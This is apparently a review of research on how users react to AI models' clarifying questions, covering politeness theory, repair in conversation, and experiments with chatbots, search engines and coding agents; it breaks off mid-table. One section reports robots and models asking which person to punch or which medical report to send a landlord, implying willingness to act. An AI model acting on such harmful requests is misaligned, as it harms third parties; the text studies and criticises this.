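The formula has limits even between people. It was designed to predict how politely someone will speak, so using it to predict how the hearer will feel is an extra step. Brown and Levinson accepted that simply adding the values might be too crude. Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019) raise the more basic difficulty that potentially offensive acts are hard to place on any scale, because their significance varies with the situation and the people interpreting them. Someone who forgot that there were two files might rate "Which March file?" a 1, while someone who named the file correctly five minutes earlier might rate it a 4. If R has to be set anew for each occasion, the formula is better at describing reactions than predicting them.

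Critics have also questioned Brown and Levinson's claim that the theory applies everywhere. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that the wish to be left alone is a poor starting point for explaining Japanese politeness, which depends more on acknowledging one's place in relation to others. People meeting for the first time in Japan use a set phrase that literally asks the other person to treat them well. On Brown and Levinson's account this request is an imposition, but Matsumoto pointed out that it honours the other person by showing dependence on them. Matsumoto and the linguist Sachiko Ide also noted that Japanese speakers must choose a level of formality even for a remark such as "Today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face.

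Defenders of the theory reply that Brown and Levinson claimed only that the two basic wants are universal, and allowed that cultures fill in the details of face differently. In 2004, Fukada and Asato also argued that the formula can handle Japanese honorifics. When the hearer has much higher status, distance and power are so large that even a harmless remark has enough weight to call for polite wording. This argument accounts for the honorifics, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders can now explain almost any polite expression by raising one of the three values.

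Matsumoto's point could apply to clarifying questions. A model that asks "Which version would you like Anna to have?" leaves the decision to the user, who may take this as respect for their authority. If so, the user would welcome the imposition itself and be hurt only by the suggestion that they were at fault.

### Insult or interruption

A user might dislike being asked "Which March file?" only because it delays getting the file, just as they would dislike a slow download without taking it personally. The explanations so far all assume that users read a social message into the question. Dingemanse and colleagues note that repair is socially sensitive because it marks someone's words as a problem, but that it also disrupts the progress of the conversation.

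The two explanations partly overlap because an interruption threatens negative face, so a finding that users dislike long or frequent questions would fit both. They differ most clearly on implied fault, which threatens positive face but doesn't add to the time or effort of answering.

The best way to tell whether users are reacting to implied fault or to the interruption is to vary the fault and keep everything else the same. Suppose a model pauses at the same point in a task, for the same length of time, and needs the same one-word answer. Some users see "The folder has two March files. Which one?" and others see "You didn't say which March file. Which one?" If users in the second group rate the model lower, or more often defend their wording ("I meant the one we've been working on"), the interruption can't explain the difference. If the two groups react alike, but annoyance rises in both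 groups when the pause is lengthened, the interruption explanation looks more plausible. That result would be less conclusive, though, because "You didn't say" may be too mild to offend anyone.

A third group could wait through an equally long pause with no question. If they are as annoyed as the users who saw the neutral question, then the question itself adds little to the annoyance of waiting. Both explanations could also be partly right, with most users annoyed by the delay and a few by feeling blamed. Rewording the question would then help only those few, while the rest would benefit more if the model asked less often or asked everything at the start.

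## Do people take a machine's question as they would a person's?

People seem to treat a machine's question partly as they would a person's. They usually answer when a chatbot asks what they meant, and they infer a robot's intentions from what it asks, but they soften their answers less for a robot than for a human. It is harder to tell whether they feel criticised, because most of the research is about how people speak to machines.

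### Two views of the machine

One view, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", is that people apply social rules to machines out of habit. The name comes from work that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass brought together in a 1996 book. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) summarises the view as the claim that people unconsciously extend politeness, reciprocity and stereotypes to computers, even though they know computers are artificial. If so, people can hear the same hint of blame in "Which March file?" when a model asks it as when a colleague does.

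The other view is that a model is a tool. A user who thinks of it this way hears no more blame in "Which March file?" than in a printer's prompt for a paper size. The question takes time to answer, and if the answer was already in the chat, it shows that the tool is faulty, but it doesn't affect the user's reputation.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, support part of this second view. They argue that chatbots have no face needs, so a rude user can't make them less cooperative by threatening those needs, and politeness isn't necessary to get a result. ChatGPT users may be starting to agree, since the prompts in the study contained fewer politeness markers in 2025 than in 2023.

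That argument concerns the machine's face, but a clarifying question puts the user's face at risk, and a user can have face to lose even if the model has none. A manager who shares a chat with the team may be embarrassed when colleagues read the model's reply that the instructions were unclear, whatever any of them believes about the model. A user alone with the model has no such audience. Goffman tied face to encounters, so whether this user has any face to lose depends on whether the chat feels like an encounter. Even if it doesn't, the question might lower the user's opinion of their own writing, as a spellchecker's red line can.

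Politeness towards machines is only indirect evidence of how people feel when a machine questions them. A user might be curt with a model because they think it has no feelings, and still feel hurt when it asks what they meant. Another might type "please" out of habit and not be bothered by the model's questions.

### How politely people treat machines

*Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 40 people answered questions from either a robot or a human. The questions threatened face and invited a disconfirming answer, as when a proud cook asks whether you liked the soup and you didn't. People used more indirect politeness in these answers when a human asked. Lumer and colleagues concluded that this contradicts the idea that people apply social strategies to machines mindlessly.

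The result counts against a strong form of the habit view, in which people treat a machine exactly as they would a person, but is compatible with a weaker form. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, cite the same experiment as evidence that saving face is so ingrained that people do it even with robots. Both interpretations can be right if people soften a "no" to a robot, but less than they would to a person. Lachenmaier and colleagues also point out that contradicting someone can threaten the face of both parties. Someone who answers a robot gently may be protecting their own image as a considerate person, whatever they believe about the robot.

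Coelho et al. (2026) found a similar mixture when German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either a person or a robotic arm that supposedly understood speech. They gave the robot more direct orders, but also used more stock polite requests, such as "Could you hold this?" With a human partner, they asked for information more often and softened their words in subtler ways. The stock phrases look like habit, while the lack of subtler softening suggests that people saw less need to adapt their words to the robot.

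Individuals also differ a great deal. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) analysed 30 typed chats in which British and American users followed a recipe with help from an assistant that a hidden person operated. They coded the users' messages for features such as thanks, praise and indirect requests, and sorted the users into four groups.

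| Group | Users | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-efficient | 16 | Typed commands such as "next", with few courtesies |
| Engagement-seeking | 6 | Asked many questions, with an occasional thank-you |
| Polite and engaged | 7 | Thanked and praised the assistant, and forgave its apologies ("no worries") |
| Hyper-polite | 1 | Thanked and praised it often, and apologised when rewording a question |

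Elsweiler and colleagues interpret the terse style as a tendency to treat the assistant as a machine, and the politest style as treating it more like a person. But nobody in these chats was knowingly talking to a person, and a busy cook may well say "next" to a friend reading out a recipe. The grouping also used total counts, so users who wrote more could look more polite. The paper's 18,000 other conversations were between language models, so they aren't evidence about people.

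Even so, the differences among the 30 users suggest that neither view fits everyone. Perhaps the people who thank and forgive an assistant are also the ones who feel criticised by it. A clarifying question would then threaten the face of some users and only delay the rest. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people how a question made them feel.

These habits may also weaken with experience. *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, a turn-by-turn analysis of 96 conversations, found that users approached the chatbot as if it were human but changed their strategies as they tried to build common ground. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite research in which politeness towards AI declined over an interaction, faster than politeness between people did. A new user might therefore hear blame in a model's first questions but not in later ones.

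A machine's own politeness may also work differently from a person's. Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people, measuring how closely neighbouring messages resembled each other in vocabulary, style and emotional tone. Messages tended to be more alike after a person hedged, apologised or said please, but less alike after ChatGPT did. This may be because users don't take a model's apology as the friendly gesture it would be from a person. But the two sets of conversations differed in other ways, since the people were equals chatting about set topics and the ChatGPT users were giving an assistant instructions. ChatGPT also apologises when it refuses or makes a mistake, and a user who then tries a different approach will write something different however they feel about the apology.

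### Asking a chatbot what it meant

Repair is a more specific test because it shows whether people still work at mutual understanding when the other party is a machine. *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) compares how people repaired misunderstandings with the same chatbot when it appeared to be a person and when it didn't. Corti's doctoral thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (2015), describes the experiment in detail.

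In London, 108 adults each talked for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often wandered off the subject. They all spoke aloud, and a researcher in another room typed their words into the program. Half read Cleverbot's replies on a screen. The other half heard the replies from a woman who sat facing them and repeated what the researcher fed into her hidden earpiece. In each half, the researcher told 25 people beforehand that the words would come from a chatbot and didn't mention chatbots to the other 29.

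Participants could have initiated repair after any of Cleverbot's 3,612 turns. Corti measured the odds that they did, meaning the chance that they did divided by the chance that they didn't. Reading the replies on a screen lowered these odds by 32%, and knowing that the words came from a program lowered them by 41%. When the estimates are combined, participants in both conditions had roughly half the odds of those in neither. Corti excluded requests that dealt with mishearing, since nobody can mishear text. In one of the screen conversations, a participant asked about a strike on the London Underground, and Cleverbot replied with something about "a celestial being". The participant answered "Fair enough" and didn't ask what it meant.

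This is evidence that people don't carry all their conversational habits over to machines. But they also had a practical reason not to ask, because Cleverbot repaired only about 22% of the problems they raised. Someone who thinks they are talking to a program may expect a less sensible answer to "What?" than someone facing another person would. Abbaschian still relies on this experiment for the claim that people initiate repair less often with artificial agents. Current models are much better at explaining what they meant, so the difference may be smaller now.

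The screen also gave participants a clue that they were talking to a program. In a related experiment in the thesis, nobody mentioned chatbots beforehand, but 14 of the 21 people who read a chatbot's replies on a screen suspected a program, compared with 3 of the 20 who heard a person speak the replies. Some participants in the main experiment who had a screen and no warning about chatbots probably guessed too.

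Above all, these figures describe users asking a machine what it meant, and a clarifying question goes the other way.

### When the chatbot asks

Cleverbot also initiated repair 210 times, so the experiment comes close to directly comparing a person's clarifying question with a machine's. On average, participants responded to about 84% of these initiations by trying to repair what they had said. Neither the screen nor the warning made a significant difference. One participant, who knew about the program, mentioned the band Nirvana. Cleverbot replied that it didn't know "anyone named Nonsense" and so didn't know what the participant was talking about. This might have sounded rude from a person, but the participant just repeated "Nirvana."

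Corti suggests that answering such a question is closer to a reflex than asking one. To ask, people have to assume that the other party can pay attention and understand, but they can answer without assuming this. On this account, the habit view describes how people answer machines better than how they question them.

The evidence for this is thin. Cleverbot initiated no repair in 18 of the 108 conversations, and 210 cases are too few to rule out a large effect. By the thesis's estimates, knowing about the program could have cut the odds of an answer to a fifth or roughly doubled them. An answer also doesn't show how the person felt about the question, since people often answer questions they resent.

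People in the related experiment did rate their comfort. On a ten-point scale, those who read the chatbot's replies on a screen averaged 5.5, while those who heard them from a person averaged 3.4. Corti thinks people expect more understanding from someone sitting opposite them, so it is more awkward when that person doesn't follow. If this applies to clarifying questions, a needless one would be more awkward from a colleague than from a model. But the ratings covered the whole conversation, and sitting opposite a stranger may be uncomfortable anyway. The experiment had no group who talked to a woman speaking for herself.

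In a stricter comparison, everyone would see the same typed question at the same point in a task, half would be told that a person wrote it and half that a model did, and all would say how criticised they felt. Neither of Corti's experiments did this. Lumer and colleagues varied who asked, but they measured how people phrased a disconfirming answer, which is evidence of tact towards the asker. Experiments that compare assistants with and without clarifying questions can show whether users mind being asked, but not whether they would mind more if a person asked.

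The indirect evidence justifies testing a model's questions for implied blame, because people still respond socially to machines at least some of the time. But we can't assume that they will feel the blame as strongly as they would from a person. The results on politeness suggest that they will often feel it less, though how tactful users are towards a machine may have little to do with how sensitive they are to its questions.

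### Implied willingness

Jackson and Williams (2019) argue in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* that asking which of two things a request means typically implies a willingness to do at least one of them. In their example, a person tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot asks whether this means Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. Even if the robot then refuses to punch Sean Bailey, it has given the impression that it might punch someone.

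This can happen even if the robot would never hit anyone. The dialogue systems that Jackson and Williams describe typically ask a clarifying question as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before working out what the speaker wants or whether the action is permissible. A robot that can reason about right and wrong may therefore ask its question before that reasoning begins.

Jackson and Williams tested the effect with online participants who watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. The first video established that a laboratory computer was running an experiment. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible the robot would think it was to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they themselves thought it was. In the second video, some saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. Others saw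 the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone then answered the two questions again.

The comparison with "inspect" separates the effect of asking from the effect of asking about something improper. Jackson and Williams report that a robot's questions about improper commands can mislead people about its moral intentions and weaken their own sense of the moral norm in that setting.

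The tool view can explain the first finding. When a program asks which folder to delete, its user has good reason to think it will delete one, even without seeing the program as a social being. The second finding is harder to explain this way. Jackson and Williams argue that people see robots as members of a community, so a robot that seems willing to break a norm can weaken that norm for everyone else. Participants may instead have learned something about the situation, such as that these computers might survive a fall. None of them saw a person ask the same question, so the experiment can't show whether a human would have had more influence. They were also only watching, and had read beforehand that it is important for robots to behave ethically.

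The same thing could happen with an AI model in an office. Suppose a user types "Send Anna's medical report to her landlord" and the model, finding two reports, asks "The one from May or the one from June?" The user is unlikely to feel insulted. If anything, the model is too obliging, because its question implies that sending one of the reports would be fine. Wording the question more politely wouldn't remove that implication. Asking "Why does the landlord need it?" would, but the user would then have to justify the request, which again risks a loss of face.

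*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) proposes a different order, in which the robot checks whether each possible meaning of a command is morally acceptable before deciding how to respond. A model that did this with the landlord request would find that neither report should go out, and could decline without asking which one the user meant. If the folder also held a report on the damp in Anna's flat, the model could ask whether the user meant that one.

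## What do clarifying questions do to users of AI assistants?

Users mostly like relevant clarifying questions from AI assistants. In a controlled experiment with 180 people, such questions made participants feel better understood and more satisfied, but participants also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more faulty ones. Irrelevant questions seem to put people off. It is less clear how much people mind being asked too often, because much of the evidence is indirect.

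### Two questions or none

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before each answer and answered the other half straight away. Each person worked through three of six scenarios, such as renting an apartment, buying a car or arranging dinner for friends.

Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the scenario left open. In one, the user needs a smart lock for their front door. The lock must have a keypad, be installed within a week, and let a neighbour in on each of eleven days to look after the cat. The scenario doesn't say whether the user would rather fit the lock themselves or pay someone to do it, so the assistant can ask. The assistant asked about two of the three parts and followed the user's choices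 in its answer.

Each person received three answers, two of which contained a planted mistake that broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend fitting the lock yourself, as the user preferred, but mention that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. Users could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside the chat. For people who got questions, one mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in a part it hadn't.

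After reading each answer, people either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask for.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
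| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, though several only narrowly. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. Most people who got questions said that being asked made them trust the answer more, but they had not used the same assistant without questions, so they had no basis for comparison.

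Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit, because users had less to change when the assistant asked questions first. Its answers then matched two of the user's own preferences, while it picked those options at random for everyone else. Users who were asked questions requested changes for reasons of taste after 11% of answers, compared with 19% in the other group.

This makes the figures for faulty answers harder to interpret, because a user who disliked the hotel might have rejected an answer without noticing that lunch was at the wrong time. More direct measures point the same way. People named the planted mistake in 38% of faulty answers when the assistant asked no questions and 30% when it did, and they left the faulty paragraph alone 57% of the time without questions and 66% with them. However, neither difference was statistically significant.

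The stronger evidence comes from comparing mistakes within the group that got questions. These users accepted 60% of answers when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They named 23% of the mistakes in the parts it had asked about and 37% of the others. This 37% is almost the same as the rate for people who got no questions, so the questions seem to have made people miss mistakes mainly on the topics the assistant raised.

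Zheng and colleagues suggest two main reasons. The first is grounding. A user who says they want to fit the lock themselves, and then sees this in the answer, has good evidence that the assistant understood the preference. They may treat the whole topic as settled, including the deadline, which the question never covered. The second is that a paragraph matching the user's choice simply looks right. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions and the better-fitting answers always came together. To separate them, researchers could collect everyone's preferences on a form beforehand and have the assistant question only half the users, so that the answers fitted both groups equally well.

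People may also have read faster partly because they were already familiar with the options from weighing them up, but that would not explain why they felt less need to double-check.

The earlier worry was that a user who had answered "The budget" would stop wondering whether the model had picked the right Anna. This experiment suggests instead that answering a question reassures users about things closely related to that question. The user may be more likely to miss that the model attached an out-of-date version of the budget, because the choice of file feels settled.

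### Did the questions feel adversarial?

These results count against the claim that users generally take clarifying questions as a challenge. People who answered six questions over three scenarios were no less satisfied than people who answered none. The first group also rated the questions at about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort.

However, these questions were unlikely to offend anyone. An AI model wrote three candidates for each topic, and Zheng and colleagues kept the one that two researchers rated highest. Each question offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback of each. A cyclist choosing earbuds, for instance, could pick a pair that can't fall off or one that fits in a pocket. Every question came before the answer, so none interrupted a task already under way. The experiment therefore doesn't test vague, repeated or needless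 questions.

This study is a particularly weak test of implied blame. Participants pressed a button to send a prepared request instead of writing their own, so a question couldn't suggest that they had expressed themselves badly. The questions also asked for unstated preferences, such as "Formal or friendly?", rather than which of two meanings the user had intended, such as "Which March file?" The researchers didn't ask whether anyone felt criticised, and a few people may have, even though average satisfaction rose.

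People asking about their own health, in their own words, have more at stake. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with such users. In the first, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two assistants. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred to wait for the answer. One of them said it was more like talking to a doctor. This may partly explain the preference, since patients expect a doctor to ask questions first, but people rarely expect this from someone they have told to send a file.

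A larger study by Sayres and colleagues had more mixed results. Each of 130 participants used a standard assistant and one trained to ask about their situation. They rated the assistant that asked questions as more helpful and better at tailoring its answers to them. But when comparing the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose for a future topic. The assistant that asked questions also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, which people could read without replying. This removed much of the delay that might make a question annoying, and the layout itself may have influenced the ratings.

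Users can also fail to realize that a clarifying question is meant to be answered. In another of these studies, the assistant put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. One participant took them for rhetorical questions to think about. Users are unlikely to feel challenged by a question they don't think they have to answer, but the assistant doesn't get the information it asked for.

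### Good questions and bad ones

Research on search engines is more useful for judging bad questions, because researchers have deliberately shown people such questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web, some with clarifying questions above the results and some without. When the task was to plan a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question asked which Bellevue the user meant and listed several, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

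Satisfaction on a five-point scale averaged 3.33 in searches with no questions, 3.65 with only good questions and 3.00 with only poor ones. Zou and colleagues don't mark any of these differences as statistically significant, and individual ratings varied widely. Still, people's views of the search's helpfulness followed the same pattern, with 72% positive after only good questions and 22% after only poor ones.

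A good question did little to make up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 2.97 in sessions where a poor question followed another poor one, 3.04 where a good question followed a poor one, and 3.33 where a good question followed another good one. A long session could contain several of these sequences, so the groups overlap and the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from the same line of research, similarly found that good questions improved both satisfaction and performance, while poor ones did harm. The two studies disagree about middling questions, such as one that asks whether the user wants Bellevue in Nebraska. The 2023 study found these harmful enough that asking nothing might be better. In the study of 89 people, sessions with only middling questions averaged 3.63, practically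 the same as those with only good ones. A wrong guess may do little harm if the user can correct it with one click.

The poor questions probably dissatisfied users because they wasted time and showed that the tool was faulty, not because users felt blamed. Someone planning a holiday who gets a question about a hospital can tell that the search engine has misunderstood, and has no reason to think that their own words were at fault. By contrast, a model's "Which March file?" may be relevant and still suggest that the user was unclear. The search engine's users could also ignore the question and scroll down. A poor question may be worse for users of a chat assistant that waits for a reply, because they can't skip it.

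Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, found that features such as a clarifying question's length and emotional tone help predict how satisfied users will be with it. This doesn't establish that shortening a question would make users more satisfied, since short questions may differ from long ones in other ways.

Logs from a working search engine also suggest that clarifying questions help users, but this evidence is weaker than the experiments. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower when users engaged with a clarifying question. But users chose whether to engage, and were probably more likely to do so when the question suited them. The paper states that the comparison is not fully representative.

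### Being asked too often

People will answer many questions if they can see the point. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a system that finds a product by asking users about it. Users answered an average of 11 to 21 questions, and 66% to 84% of them found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. This is direct evidence that people have a limit, although it may be very different at work than in a shopping game. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description, so extra questions don't always bring reliable information.

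Asking at every opportunity also had drawbacks in the search experiment. When Zou and colleagues showed a question with every search, sessions lasted more than 100 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds without questions. Users were no more satisfied than without questions, even in sessions that included good ones. But those sessions usually included bad questions too, so people may have disliked the bad questions more than the number of questions. To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment would have to increase the number of questions while keeping them all relevant.

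Recent field evidence comes mostly from software developers who use coding agents, AI models that write and run code over many steps. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on their work in another 45.7%, often with a correction or a report that something had failed.

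There was plenty of friction even though the agents seldom asked questions. More questions might have prevented some of it, but the bugs developers reported may not all have come from misunderstood requests. The logs also contain so few questions that it is hard to tell from them whether developers would have found more questions irritating.

Requests for permission are more common in this work. An agent may ask before it runs a command or changes a file, as in the earlier "Send it?" example. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents lightened their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

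Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users switched on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They apparently prefer stepping in when they see a problem to approving each action. Irritation at the requests would explain this, but so would trust in the agent or a better sense of where it goes wrong. Neither the survey result nor the records measure how a question makes people feel.

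The papers that warn most directly against asking too many questions offer weaker evidence that the questions irritate users. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes limits on how often an agent interrupts, but its conversations use simulated users. Two paid annotators compared pairs of these conversations and rated the burden. They could see how many questions the agent asked, but it wasn't interrupting their own work. *CONTRA* (2026), which describes a method for choosing questions about code, relies on earlier research for the claim that excessive questions are a problem, and gives the example of an agent that asks about something the requirements already state.

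Tianpan.co's *AI Clarification Dialogues That Actually Converge* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a user who answers one question and then gets another. It argues that such users lose trust and start to fill every message with background, which takes longer than answering questions would have. This is opinion, but researchers could test it by checking whether people's messages get longer after an assistant repeatedly questions them.

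It is therefore plausible that people get irritated when an assistant asks too much, and the shopping study shows that some give up. But the experiments better support two narrower claims, that people like relevant questions and dislike irrelevant ones. The evidence from coding agents doesn't overturn either claim.

### The cost that users don't notice

Users can usually tell when a question takes effort or time, or when it annoys them. According to Zheng and colleagues, *Ask Before or After?*, a 2026 paper by Jung, Ho and colleagues, found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, people found the answers equally demanding to evaluate with and without questions. That rating didn't include the work of answering the questions, so the two findings are compatible.

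Delay can also improve how users judge an answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated answers that arrived after two seconds as less thoughtful and less useful than answers that took between nine and twenty seconds. A short wait may suggest care, but a task that stalls while the user is away probably doesn't.

A user who notices one of these problems can ignore the question, tell the model to stop asking, or switch to another assistant. But nothing warns users when they check the assistant's work less. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, users who got questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, so they had no reason to complain, and the questions would look like a success in a satisfaction survey. When people said afterwards that they hadn't noticed a mistake, they had nearly always left the faulty paragraph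 unchanged, and they left it unchanged about a quarter of the time even when they said they had noticed.

The size of this effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Participants didn't have to live with the lock or the apartment, and people might check more carefully when they are spending their own money. But the instructions told participants to compare each answer with the requirements, a reminder ordinary users don't get. The planted mistakes were also relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. The experiment can't show whether clarifying questions would make such factual errors harder to catch.

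Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should do extra checking on the topics it has asked about, since users are least likely to find mistakes there. It could also show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the answer rest on assumptions. They warn that merely marking a topic as covered could strengthen the impression that it needs no more attention. Another option is to ask users, after the answer, to compare the plan with their requirements, though this adds effort and may itself irritate them.

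Making questions more pleasant wouldn't reduce this problem and might worsen it, if people check less because they feel understood. Bad questions don't seem to make people more careful either. In the search experiment by Zou and colleagues, people tended to spend less time on a page of results after a poor question than after a good one.

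## Which ways of asking keep the exchange cooperative?

A clarifying question is most likely to keep an exchange cooperative if it shows the user exactly what is unclear and takes little effort to answer. People usually ask each other this way, a pattern researchers have found in 12 languages. In a few experiments, people liked chatbots that offered options or explained what had gone wrong. But most recent studies of AI systems compare asking with not asking, so the evidence for one wording over another still comes largely from human conversation.

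### From "Huh?" to a guess

The 12-language study by Dingemanse and colleagues sorts repair initiations into three types. An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without locating it. A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Most restricted offers are candidate understandings, though some just repeat the speaker's words as a question.

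People used all three types in every language. On average, the three made up 92% of the repair initiations.

People also tend to choose the most specific type they can. When nothing made the speaker hard to hear or follow, an initiation had an estimated 39% chance of being an open request. That chance rose to 78% when there was background noise, and to 76% when people had talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else. After a relatively long turn, it fell to 31%. So people mostly say "Huh?" when they have caught too little to ask anything more specific. If an open request failed, the next attempt had only a 17% chance of being another one.

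A typed chat has no background noise and the model receives the whole message, so it should rarely ask "Can you clarify?" People seldom ask this twice in a row, and if a model does, the user could reasonably conclude that it hasn't read the message properly.

Dingemanse and colleagues see some altruism in this pattern. A selfish listener would say "Huh?" every time and leave the work to the speaker. In their recordings, open requests averaged 3.7 characters, restricted requests 10.4 and restricted offers 13.0. More specific questions shift repair work from the speaker to the listener.

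Repair adds little length to a conversation, whichever type people choose. On average, the question and the solution together are no longer than the original turn. When the researchers instead paired repairs with randomly chosen turns, the repairs were 1.7 times as long as those turns. People keep repairs short by replacing only the part that caused the problem.

The choice of question therefore mainly affects how the work is divided between the asker and the answerer. This matters more when a model is asking, because it can write a longer question with almost no extra effort, while the user has to type every word of the answer. But the user also has to read the question, so a guess that comes with a paragraph of preamble saves them less effort.

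Kendrick counted the formats in 227 English cases from 15 recordings of informal conversation.

| Format | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate understanding | "About GPs again" | 28.2% |
| Open request | "What?" | 18.5% |
| Question word, alone or with a repeat | "Which wall." | 18.1% |
| Repeat | "Kubota?" | 17.6% |
| Outright correction | "Butterfield." | 5.7% |
| Everything else | "What do you mean?" | 11.9% |

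In the first example, Liz says she had another argument about "that thing", and Charlotte guesses what the thing was. People generally just say the guess. Only 2 of the 64 guesses in this collection began with "you mean", although textbook examples often do. "The March budget?" is therefore closer to ordinary talk than "Just to confirm, are you referring to the March budget?"

In 1977, Schegloff and colleagues had already ranked English formats by "strength", or how precisely they locate the problem. From weakest to strongest, the formats are "Huh?", a question word alone, a question word with a partial repeat, a partial repeat alone, and "you mean" with a guess. People sometimes switch to a stronger format partway through a question. When a visitor says they are staying until Monday, the listener starts to repeat "Til-", then switches to "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow". People also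 move up the scale when they are still confused. Someone who hears about a cousin's teaching job asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The answer is no, and the listener then understands that Columbia is the name of the place.

### Why a guess costs the least

If a guess is right, the other person can just answer "yes". In their 2014 paper on repair formats, Dingemanse and colleagues explain why guessing disturbs a conversation so little. A listener can only make a sensible guess after hearing the words and working out most of their meaning, so a guess shows that the listener has been paying attention. By guessing, the listener also helps solve the problem. The 12-language data fit this account, since the speaker's solution was longest, relative to the original turn, after an open request and shortest after a restricted offer.

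Even a wrong guess can be easy to correct. In a Russian recording, one speaker says that a woman was in the town of Novogorny. The other asks whether she was at her father's, and the first replies "At her grandmother's", without needing to say no.

However, a guess is weaker evidence of attention from a model than from a person. People seldom guess unless they have understood most of what was said, but a language model can write a fluent guess about a message it has badly misread. The guess still saves the user some typing, but it doesn't prove that the model understood the rest of the message.

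A guess can also turn into a correction. If the user asks for "the March forecast" and the model replies "You mean the March budget?", the change of word suggests that the user chose the wrong one. Dingemanse and colleagues note that when a guess sounds like a better way of putting something, the original speaker becomes fully responsible for the problem. The model can reduce this risk by keeping the user's words where possible.

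People care about more than being specific. Svennevig (2008), in *Trying the easiest solution first in other-initiation of repair*, found that they prefer to start with the least serious explanation for a problem, so they often treat trouble with understanding as trouble with hearing. The person being asked sometimes anticipates the more serious problem and explains or modifies what they said instead of repeating it, even though the question suggests the listener misheard.

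This can conflict with the preference for specific questions, because a very specific question shows that the listener heard clearly. Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people weigh several principles when they choose a format. They cite research on German officials talking to citizens, where the usual preference for more specific questions may be reversed. A model talking to a stranger may be more like that situation than like a chat between friends.

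A model can choose the mildest true explanation for its question, though it can't honestly say that it misheard a typed message. Saying that two files match a request sounds milder than calling the request vague, which in turn sounds milder than calling it unwise. "The folder has two March files" is specific about the problem without criticising the user. This extends Svennevig's finding by analogy, since the research was on people talking to each other.

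### One request in six formats

Suppose again that the user types "Send Anna the March file" and the folder holds a March budget and a list of March invoices. The model could respond in six ways.

| Format | What the model writes | What it implies about blame | What the user must do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Can you clarify?" | Something is wrong with the message, but not what | Find the problem and fix it | The user explains the wrong thing |
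| Restricted request | "Which March file?" | The user's phrase was not enough | Name the file | The user remembers only one file |
| Candidate understanding | "The March budget?" | Little, since the model shares the work | Say yes or correct it | The user agrees without thinking |
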